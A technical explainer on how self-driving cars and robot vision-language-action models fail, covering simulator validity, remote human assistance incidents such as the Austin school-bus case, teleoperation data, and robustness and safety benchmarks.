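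The method greatly reduces the computing needed, but *f* has to be estimated from real-world data. If pedestrians step out on one trip in 20,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and the mistake won't show up in the simulated results. The formula also requires *g*(*x*) to be above zero for every situation that can cause a crash. Crashes in situations the simulator can't produce are left out of the estimate, however common those situations are on the road.

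Suppose a hazard that the simulator doesn't model occurs once per million real miles. A fleet that drives a billion real miles would encounter it about 1,000 times. If the cars crash in 2 percent of those encounters, the fleet would have about 20 crashes that would not have appeared in simulation. Simulating another billion miles would cost about $8,000 at GIGAFLOW's prices, but it still wouldn't produce the hazard.

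Developers learn about a rare hazard from real driving. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would have included about 200 encounters with a hazard that occurs once every million miles, and one good recording could be enough to start generating variations in simulation. Simulation is therefore much better at exploring a known danger than at finding an unknown one. It can, however, produce new combinations of familiar elements that no one has seen together, such as low sun, a late merge and a van in the next lane.

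### Do simulated results match real ones?

Researchers can check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real machine. Robot arms are convenient for this because they fail often and their failures cost little. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies in a learned simulator with their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests, and found a correlation of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 for success rates on general handling tasks but 0.84 for total scores. It also notes that policies that work on the real robot don't work as well in its simulator.

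When simulated and real scores are highly correlated, policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, but the simulated success rates can still be wrong. In *GSWorld* (2025), one policy succeeded in 50 percent of real trials and 41 percent of simulated ones, and another in 55 percent and 43.5 percent. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator will underestimate a policy's real success rate.

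*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports the least favorable results for simulation. It compared three existing simulators with 1,115 real trials, ranking five policies after changes to the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. The table shows how closely each simulator's ranking matched the real one, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning no relationship.

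| Simulator | Lighting and image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real robot's perfectly when the wording changed but no better than chance when the lighting changed, so agreement on one kind of change is poor evidence of agreement on another. Layout changes appeared to do the most damage in VLA-Arena, while new objects did the most on the real robot, so a developer relying on the simulator could have worked on the wrong weakness. Giving the policies a little extra training in REALM raised REALM's average to 0.875. But any single figure is uncertain with only five policies, because two unrelated rankings would match at 0.7 or better about 12 percent of the time.

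*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, combining a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate valid bounds on a robot's real-world performance. The real trials are essential because they show how far off the simulator is.

These studies concern policies that often fail. A simulator that left out a one-in-a-million hazard could still achieve a correlation of 0.99 with real results, since the hazard would almost never come up in a few hundred real trials. For cars, such rare failures matter most. Comparing simulated and real results is also much harder for cars, because measuring a crash rate takes millions of miles of driving, while a few dozen trials give a rough success rate for a robot arm.

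Waymo has driven enough miles to compare simulated outcomes with real ones, but its world-model announcement doesn't include that comparison. Waymo could run a smaller check without waiting for crashes. It could simulate the freeway closures that its cars entered in May and November 2026, using the software the cars were running at the time, and publish how often the simulated cars enter them too.

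## Does remote human control reveal failures or cover them up?

Remote human control can reveal failures or cover them up. When a person helps the software, as with the cones across a lane, the developer can see where it struggled, but only if the developer keeps a record of the help. Similarly, when people control robots to produce training data, developers decide which attempts to keep.

### From an operator's hands to a robot's joints

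To record a demonstration, an operator may wear a virtual-reality headset and hold a controller in each hand. The equipment measures the position *x* of each hand many times a second. The robot's arms have different lengths and joints from the operator's, so copying the angles of the operator's elbow and shoulder would put the robot's hand in the wrong place. A common solution is for software to search for joint angles *q* that put the hand in the right place:

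minimize ‖*f*(*q*) − *x*‖² + λ‖*q* − *q*now‖²

Here *f*(*q*) is the hand position that the angles *q* would produce, and *q*now is the robot's current angles. The second term discourages sudden jumps, and λ sets how strongly. The angles also have to stay within the joints' limits, so if the operator reaches farther than the robot can, the robot's hand stops short. On a humanoid, a balance controller may change the motion again. Some developers avoid the search by having the operator move a pair of arms with the same joints as the robot's, so the robot can copy their angles directly.

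Remote operators lose some information. A person screwing on a lid by hand can feel the thread catch, but an operator with ordinary hand controllers has to judge it from images. The images also arrive late. If the operator reacts to an image that is 0.3 seconds old, an object moving at half a meter per second has already traveled 15 centimeters, and the recording pairs the operator's action with the wrong position. Operators can compensate by moving slowly and pausing, but a policy trained on their recordings may learn the pauses too.

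Another problem is that the operator may see things the robot's cameras can't. For example, an operator standing beside the robot may see a cup that a box hides from the cameras. The policy then cannot reproduce the operator's choice, which breaks one of the conditions for Foster and colleagues' guarantee. Restricting the operator to the robot's cameras fixes this mismatch, but makes the operator more likely to miss something next to the robot's elbow.

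### What happens to failed attempts

Suppose an operator tries to assemble 1,000 cardboard boxes, and the cardboard slips in 100 of the attempts. The operator recovers in 60 cases and gives up in 40. If the developer discards the failures, 60 recoveries remain among 960 demonstrations. If the developer also discards untidy successes, no recoveries remain, and the trained policy has no examples of what to do when the cardboard slips.

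Developers have a good reason to discard failed attempts, because behavior cloning copies every action in its training data, including the one that caused the failure. Learning from a failed attempt requires a way to distinguish the good actions from the bad ones.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, called RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The main experiments used two robot arms on a fixed base, so the results concern handling objects, not walking. The policy received images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers, but no direct measurement of touch.

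The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task. It makes some attempts alone, while in others an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert decides when to step in. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, called the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Its estimates give each action a score called the advantage:

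advantage = expected steps left before − steps taken − expected steps left after

If the robot had 400 steps left and has 330 left after taking 50, the advantage is 400 − 50 − 330 = 20, because it progressed faster than expected. If a slip leaves it with 500, the advantage is −150. The policy trains on all the actions, each labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. The operator's corrections are always labeled positive. In operation, the developer gives the policy the positive label so that it favors better actions.

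In box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second. The final policy succeeded about 90 percent of the time at folding the box and at labeling it, within a ten-minute limit. RECAP roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry.

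These gains don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the robots also learned from their own attempts. In a simpler laundry test without corrections, the success rate rose above 90 percent after one round. In another, the researchers laid out a shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a known fault without an operator's help, at least when the fault is easy to reproduce.

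Amin and colleagues found corrections most useful for large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the task. Even experts vary in how well they correct the robot, and they can't easily teach it to work faster. Corrections may also distort the value function. If an operator rescues a slipping box and the attempt counts as a success, the value function learns that such slips usually end well, although the robot alone might have dropped the box. To avoid this, the developer could separately score the part of the attempt before the takeover.

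*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoids that work in shops, arguing that a policy tuned on teleoperated demonstrations can only be as good as those demonstrations. Like the original method, it uses the value function only during training, so the function does not warn staff when an attempt in the shop is going badly.

None of these success rates measures safety. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, which is harmless. But a robot that narrowly misses someone's fingers and then finishes the box may still get a success label, unless the labeler is told to look for near misses.

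### Robots sold with a person on call

A company can also sell a humanoid before its software can do everything the customer wants. When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, its offer included remote employees who could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Their guidance gives the developer demonstrations of the tasks the software can't do, in real homes that are hard to imitate in a laboratory.

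Remote control also makes the robot's results hard to interpret. Suppose customers request 100 chores. The software attempts the 70 easier ones and succeeds at 90 percent of them, while operators handle the other 30 and succeed at 98 percent. The robot completes about 92 chores. If the software could do only 20 percent of the harder ones, it would have completed 69 chores on its own. A customer or regulator who sees only the finished chores can't tell how many the software would have completed alone.

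### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB used video to reconstruct the Austin school-bus incident of January 12, 2026, which happened after Waymo's recall. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop.

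An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

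The Waymo had stopped correctly, but the agent's answer led it to break the law. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent said no. The wording of the prompt may have contributed because it combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestion. That protection is weakest when it matters most, because the software asks for help when it is unsure. Suppose it puts a 70 percent chance on the signals being active, and the agent answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No," the chance that the signals are active is still:

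(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

An 11 percent chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high when the car could wait another minute instead. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car should need more than one agent's answer before it passes a possible school bus. A second agent could check the image, or the car could wait until the bus moved.

As with Waymo's other violations in Austin, the public knows about this error partly because the bus had cameras.

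### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles an hour. By October 2026, the company had told NHTSA about five crashes under remote control, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) includes the crash narratives for the first two. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the third, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* covers the last two.

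| Date and city | Before the crash | Object struck | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Stopped at the roadside and would not move forward | Metal fence, after climbing a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | Construction barricade | About 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end road | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
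| August 2026, Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | In an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

The only person reported injured in these accounts is the safety monitor in the fence crash, whose injuries were minor according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

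Delay may help explain the faster crashes. The operator sees the car where it was when the camera took the picture, and the command to brake then has to travel back. Motional reported delays of 0.3 seconds from the car to its staff and 0.08 seconds in the other direction. With those delays, a car moving at 10 miles an hour would travel 1.7 meters before starting to brake, plus the distance it covered while the operator reacted. Tesla has not disclosed its delays.

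At 0.4 miles an hour, however, a car moves only about 5 centimeters in 0.3 seconds. In the August crashes, the operators may have been unable to judge the gap on a screen. Approaching the hidden tree stump more slowly would have reduced the damage but not made the stump visible.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the crash data ended in a collision. This would be true even if the operators were excellent, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires reports of certain crashes, and a takeover that prevents a crash doesn't lead to a report. Five crashes would be a rate of 1 percent in 500 takeovers, but 0.01 percent in 50,000. Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers.

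*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an independent newsletter, reports 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Remote staff were driving in five of them, which suggests a high crash rate per mile, since they probably drive a very small share of the miles. But remote staff take over in tight places, where a driver in the seat might also scrape something.

The reports also do not reliably show who was driving. Tesla filed all five with its automated system as "verified engaged," according to Motorhead, and in two of them it did not mark a remote operator in the field for the driver. Those two crashes can be identified as remotely driven only from the written narratives, which Tesla kept redacted until May 2026. Anyone using only the data fields would have blamed the software for the fence crash. The software's actual failure was getting stuck, which the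 public learned only because the remote rescue ended in a crash.

Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. Electrek reported that Waymo said in February 2026 it had never used this tool outside training. This comparison favors Waymo on remote driving but doesn't cover bad advice. The Austin bus incident involved no crash, so crash reports would not include it.

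### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings the next month in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven would say how often remote workers help their vehicles.

Waymo was the only company with staff abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that half of its agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents need a local driver's license but not an American one. One-way delays averaged 0.15 seconds for Waymo's domestic agents and 0.25 seconds for those overseas. Waymo argued that distance matters less than network quality, and Markey's office replied that the delay figures undermine that argument.

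An extra tenth of a second of delay could affect someone steering a moving car, but it makes little difference to an agent answering a question from a stopped one. The report acknowledges that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. It also uses the Austin incident to raise questions about licenses and delay. Neither seems likely to explain the incident, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus's signals were still active when the answer arrived, but the NTSB has not ruled either out.

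All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Several added that a car can reach a safe stop, usually by pulling over, if it loses contact with its remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected that the companies were assuming the car could find such a stop without guidance, a fair concern in a construction zone or a blocked lane.

Waymo's staffing figures put a rough limit on how much help its cars receive. With 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, each car could get at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour on average if the whole fleet was in service. That could mean one long request or eight ten-second requests, so the limit doesn't show how often the software needs help.

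Remote assistance could fail if many cars requested help at once. If a power cut made 700 cars do so at the same time, and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait five minutes. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. A shortage of remote agents is one possible cause of such a jam.

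### Counting the help

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips, and remote agents help with 2,000 of them. On ten of those trips, an agent gives a bad answer that leads to a traffic violation. If the company counts only violations, it has one failure in 10,000 trips. If it also counts requests to agents, it finds that the software needed help on one trip in 50. As with Tesla's supervised driving, the violation rate measures the software and the people together.

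To find the software's own failure rate, the company has to record each request along with the sensor data, the answer the software considered most likely, the agent's answer and what happened next. Engineers can then replay the scene in a simulator and let the software act on its best guess. Some of the 2,000 requests will prove unnecessary because the software would have chosen correctly. Others would have ended in a violation or a crash, failures that the agents' help kept out of the results.

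A drop in requests for help doesn't prove that the software has improved either. It may be handling more situations correctly, or an update may have made it overconfident, so that it drives past a school bus without asking. Both look the same in a log of requests, so reviewers would also have to check a random sample of trips on which the car never asked for help.

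## What failures come with foundation-model pretraining?

Pretraining is one way to try to make a machine handle situations that its own recordings don't cover, so that it needs less remote help. A network trained on a huge collection of images and text can tell a mug from a bowl, or a fire engine from a bus, before it has controlled anything. This seems to help with unfamiliar objects. But many models that complete nearly every task in a standard test fail when a camera image freezes, and some knock things over while completing the task.

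### From images and text to motor commands

Developers train a VLA in two rounds. In the first, a network learns to predict text from images and earlier text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict captions well, the network has to learn to recognize which objects are in a picture and how they are arranged.

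In the second round, the developer trains the network on recordings of robots or cars, many of them made by teleoperation. Each example pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate," with the recorded action. Many models also receive proprioception, the machine's measurements of its own joints or hand position. This round is usually behavior cloning with a better starting point, so compounding errors and misleading cues remain problems.

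The model also needs a way to output motion. Early VLAs represented actions as discrete tokens (Higham, Izzo et al., *Is Success All You Need?*, 2026). If one command can move the robot's hand up to 5 centimeters either way along a line, dividing that range into 256 bins gives steps of about 0.4 millimeters. The model then chooses a bin the way it would choose a word. If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the model can give each side a probability of 50 percent and then pick one.

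Newer models mostly output continuous motion. The simplest method, regression, predicts the numbers directly. With a squared-error loss, the best single prediction for the vase is the average of the two paths, which leads straight into it. Flow matching avoids this problem. During training, it mixes a recorded action *a* with random noise *z*, using a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − *τ*)*z* + *τa*

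The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, *a* − *z*, given the mixture, the images, the instruction and *τ*. When it runs, it starts with new noise and follows its own predictions in a few steps until it reaches an action. Some starting points lead to the left of the vase and others to the right.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) used ten of these steps for π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model, and four for NVIDIA's GR00T. Their version of π0.5 predicted ten actions at a time, and the robot carried out five before the model processed new images. At 20 actions a second, the robot moved for a quarter of a second without responding to new camera input.

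### What pretraining adds

Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its RT-2 model, which started from a large vision-language model, succeeded in 62 percent of trials in situations that the robot's training data did not cover. Its predecessor RT-1, which lacked that pretraining, succeeded in 32 percent. RT-2 was also a far larger network, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee this benefit. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLAs on a shared set of 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, then tested them around obstacles with shapes that weren't in the demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs, but its predecessor π0 succeeded in only 0.7 percent and OpenVLA in 12.7 percent. All three start from networks pretrained on images and text.

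Cui and colleagues credit π0.5's lead to joint training on internet data and on planning smaller steps within a task. They did not train a version of π0.5 without these elements, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Disturbing one thing at a time

Most robustness tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a single robot arm moves bowls, mugs and boxes, mostly on a tabletop. Developers usually train their models on demonstrations of the same tasks, which helps explain scores above 95 percent. These tests don't include walking or anything equivalent to a fall or a 40-mile-an-hour crash.

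*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models by disturbing one thing at a time. It used 22 disturbances at three strengths each, including blurred images, extra clauses in the instruction, errors in the reported hand position and delayed commands. With 40 tasks and five random seeds, each model had 13,200 disturbed runs, plus 200 clean runs for comparison.

| Model | How it outputs actions | Clean success | Success when disturbed |
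|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | Discrete tokens | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Flow matching | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | Continuous prediction | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| CogACT | Diffusion | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | Decodes a learned action code | 79.0% | 39.7% |

AVA-VLA beat CogACT on the clean tasks by only two runs out of 200. Under disturbance, CogACT led by almost nine percentage points, so the clean scores did not predict which model would handle disturbance better.

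Some disturbances hurt every model. Covering part of the camera image cut the models' success rate to a third of its undisturbed level on average, and delaying commands cut it to about half of that undisturbed level. The effect of other disturbances varied widely by model. Adding one competing clause to the instruction, with the original left in place, reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2 percent of their undisturbed success rate, while the other five models kept between 60 and 73 percent.

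The strength of a disturbance can also change how models rank. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67 percent of its clean success rate and TBD-VLA about 68 percent, so a developer who tested only mild blur would have rated them about equal. With strong blur, TBD-VLA stayed at about 68 percent, while π0.5 fell to 0.5 percent.

The overall scores don't predict success in a real workplace. Ten of the 22 disturbances affect vision, and the average gives all 22 equal weight. A warehouse with steady lighting and a slow wireless network would need a different mix of disturbances. All the models also ran with the same time limit and number of actions per prediction, which may have suited some better than others.

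### Black and frozen cameras

Chen and colleagues measured only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that stopped partway and one that swept a glass off the table would both count as failures. Suh and colleagues also recorded how the robot moved. They replaced the wrist camera's image with a black or frozen one for π0.5 and GR00T, while a second camera showing the whole scene kept working. Each row below covers 150 simulated runs by models that also received proprioception.

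| Model and wrist camera | Completed the task | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, normal | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| GR00T, normal | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| GR00T, frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |

A frozen camera image is more dangerous than a black one because it looks normal. For the first 20 steps, the models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera, but by steps 50 to 79 the two sets of commands had almost nothing in common. This is probably because the frozen image still shows the hand in its old position, so the model keeps commanding a movement the robot has already made. A black image disrupts the commands at once, and the robot tends to move less.

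But a black image caused more dropped objects when the wrist camera failed after the robot had closed its gripper. π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0 percent of these runs with proprioception and 28.7 percent without it. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7 and 42.7 percent.

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials for each condition. The robot put a block in a bowl every time with working cameras, and never when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. When the scene camera's image was black, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those it touched something it shouldn't have. In simulation, freezing also pushed joints closer to their limits, but the real arm did not consistently reproduce this.

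One remedy is to black out a camera image in 20 percent of the training examples. When the scene camera's image froze, this raised π0.5's success rate from 2.7 to 53.0 percent. It also reduced how often the robot disturbed other objects. Another remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces the faulty camera's input with an average taken from normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised the success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of runs in which the robot moved another object rose from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. A robot that moves more can complete more tasks but also hit more things, so a repair that raises the success rate can make the robot less safe.

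### Faults in the robot's body

A VLA can also fail when its cameras work but its body doesn't respond as it did in the training data. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one of a simulated arm's seven joints at a time, and π0.5's average success on LIBERO fell from 96.6 to 48.4 percent. Success was zero when one joint near the base was locked, but 86.9 percent when one near the hand was locked.

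Some tasks are impossible with a locked joint, so the researchers also tested joints that were stiff but could still move. Increasing one joint's friction to 150 times its normal setting reduced π0.5's average success rate to 61.4 percent, although the arm could still reach every position it needed.

In another test, the researchers released the locked joint partway through the task. The longer it had been locked, the less often the model recovered, even though the arm was fully working again. This is the same compounding problem, because the fault had moved the robot into positions that its training data didn't cover.

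Training π0.5 against other disturbances didn't help with locked joints. A version trained with RobustVLA, which covers disturbed inputs and noisy commands, averaged 47.5 percent, slightly below the ordinary version. Jo and colleagues raised the average to 55.2 percent, still far below normal, by adding a small network that estimates the fault from recent joint movements and corrects the commands.

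### Finishing the task and finishing it safely

Most benchmarks count a task as a success if the objects end up in the right place. In one LIBERO run, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again, and the run still counted as a success. Higham and colleagues studied successful runs like this one. After they changed the camera's viewpoint, π0.5 and another model, VLANeXt, had similar success rates on one group of tasks, 69.7 and 68.0 percent. But π0.5's successful runs took 22.5 percent longer than before and involved 37.8 percent more opening and closing of the gripper. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2 and 2.5 percent.

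Longer or clumsier runs aren't necessarily dangerous. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety more directly by applying eight rules to simulated runs, leaving out any rule that a task required the robot to break. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object that wasn't part of the task moved more than 5 millimeters, or the robot tilted a held object by more than 15 degrees.

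Fifteen models succeeded in over 90 percent of their tabletop runs, but each was unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of its runs. In simulated kitchens, the nine models tested broke at least one rule in 38 to 56 percent of their successful runs. More successful models were not always safer. On the tabletop, GR00T-N1.7 completed 94.2 percent of its tasks and OpenVLA completed 69.4 percent, but 77.4 percent of OpenVLA's runs were safe, compared with 72.0 percent of GR00T-N1.7's.

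These percentages depend on strict rules. A run counts as unsafe if the robot pushes a salt shaker 6 millimeters, though few people would call that an accident. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every model broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule. Some violations may come from the simulator. Half of the runs that broke a force limit on the tabletop never exceeded it for more than one control step in a row. A physics engine can produce brief false forces like these, and one threw a can out of a basket in Zhou and colleagues' study. In a small trial on a real arm that applied only some of the rules, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

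One would still expect this gap between success and safety from how these models train, because their objective rewards matching a recorded movement, not keeping the force low or leaving the salt shaker alone. Fan and colleagues showed that a more direct objective can help. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting point, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. Success labels alone could not have produced this improvement, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

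LIBERO-Safety uses a stricter definition of success, in which any safety violation ends the run and counts as a failure. When the arm had to work around a simulated human hand holding an object, π0.5 succeeded in 51 to 59 percent of runs, depending on the difficulty. In the hardest of these tests, about 10 percent of runs ended in a collision and 39 percent failed in some other way. Across the benchmark, non-collision failures included hesitating until time ran out and reaching for the wrong object.

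Cui and colleagues conclude from the same test that more demonstrations make a model safer and more successful. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, collisions fell from 12.7 to 10.0 percent and success rose from 48.9 to 51.3 percent. But with 500 demonstrations, the success rate varied by about 6 points between training runs, so the 2.4-point gain could be due to chance.

Even a small rearrangement of the scene can make a model less safe with little effect on its success rate. In a different test, changing the layout of the objects raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent but lowered its success rate by less than 2 points. Tests with RedVLA, a method that searches for dangerous arrangements, also showed that the position of a hazardous object can lead a model to act unsafely during an otherwise ordinary task.

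*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that changes to the scene or the images reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording. It also found that weaker models fail more dangerously instead of more cautiously. Similarly, in the rule-based results, 58 percent of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22 percent of successful ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a robot in difficulty will stop.

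### Do different designs fail differently?

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, studied three policies to see whether each way of producing actions has its own kind of failure. If so, developers could choose tests to match the model. VQ-BeT uses discrete codes, Diffusion Policy gradually turns noise into continuous motion, and ACT predicts short sequences of continuous motion. In simulation, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block across a flat surface, while ACT passed a cube between two arms.

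For each run, Gupta measured how often the commands reversed direction, how abruptly the acceleration changed (jerk) and how often the commands exceeded a speed limit. For each measure, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A probability of 0.5 means the measure predicts failure no better than a coin toss.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
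|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Frequent reversals were a sign of failure in all three policies. Jerk was a strong sign only for VQ-BeT, perhaps because jumps between discrete codes make the motion uneven. Speed violations predicted failure poorly, so software that checks only for excessive speed would miss many failures in which the robot smoothly does the wrong thing.

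Gupta describes VQ-BeT's failures as jerky and Diffusion Policy's as smooth but stalled. The evidence for stalling is weak. Diffusion Policy stalled for 117 steps across 200 runs, less than 0.5% of all steps, and stalling did not predict failure.

The sample also can't support a general rule about VLAs. It includes one trained network of each kind, and ACT performed a different task from the other two. Diffusion Policy is also about seven times as large as VQ-BeT. None of the networks starts from a model pretrained on images and text, so they aren't VLAs in the usual sense. Gupta acknowledges that the pattern is untested for OpenVLA and π0.

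In larger models too, the way a model produces actions isn't enough to predict which disturbances will make it fail. π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 both use flow matching, but strong motion blur reduced π0.5's success rate to nearly zero and affected GR00T-N1.7 less. This design choice may still influence what the failures look like.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some VLAs for cars output a written explanation along with a path. The 2025 paper on NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 describes training on recorded drives labeled with short causal explanations, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. People and other AI models added these labels after the drives, so they give a likely reason for the driver's action, which may not be the real one.

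The car's explanation can still disagree with the path it plans. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward paths that match the stated maneuver, and measured a 37 percent relative improvement in consistency between reasoning and action. If the two had matched in 60 percent of cases before, for example, they would match in about 82 percent afterward, and nearly one explanation in five would still be wrong about what the car was going to do.

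Consistency between a car's explanation and its path also doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the explanation is "the right lane is clear, so continue," and the path leads into a row of cones in that lane. A consistency check can catch a car that doesn't do what its explanation describes, but it would miss this error because the explanation and the path share it.

Even a correct explanation may have nothing to do with why the model chose its path. The explanation might mention traffic cones while the path depends on the brake lights of the car ahead. On most roads the car would still slow down, so the problem would appear only when it reached cones with no car in front. A developer could remove the cones from a simulated scene and check whether both the explanation and the path change. They could also replace the explanation with a different one and check whether the path changes to match.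 If it doesn't, engineers shouldn't rely on the explanation to diagnose a crash.

Pretrained models can misjudge whether an instruction is safe even when they don't have to move a robot. Cui and colleagues gave two models images and unsafe instructions, and counted how often each refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP, which uses explicit reasoning, refused 56 percent of the malicious instructions and 36 percent of the subtle ones. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning helps with harder cases, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that. Neither model controlled a robot in this test, so the scores don't show whether a refusal would have stopped a robot from acting.

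### What counts as unfamiliar?

A developer who trains a policy only on the company's own recordings can search them for cones, school buses or glass bowls. If the recordings contain no glass bowls, a glass bowl is a fair test of how the policy handles something new. A pretrained model, however, may have been trained on thousands of online pictures of glass bowls. The developer usually can't check, because few robot developers pretrain the model themselves, and the companies that do rarely publish a full list of the data.

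The hardest tests in LIBERO-Safety have this limitation. The researchers kept those tasks out of the demonstrations used to train the models, but they could not control what the models had trained on earlier. Success could mean that a model can handle new objects, or that it had already trained on pictures of similar ones.

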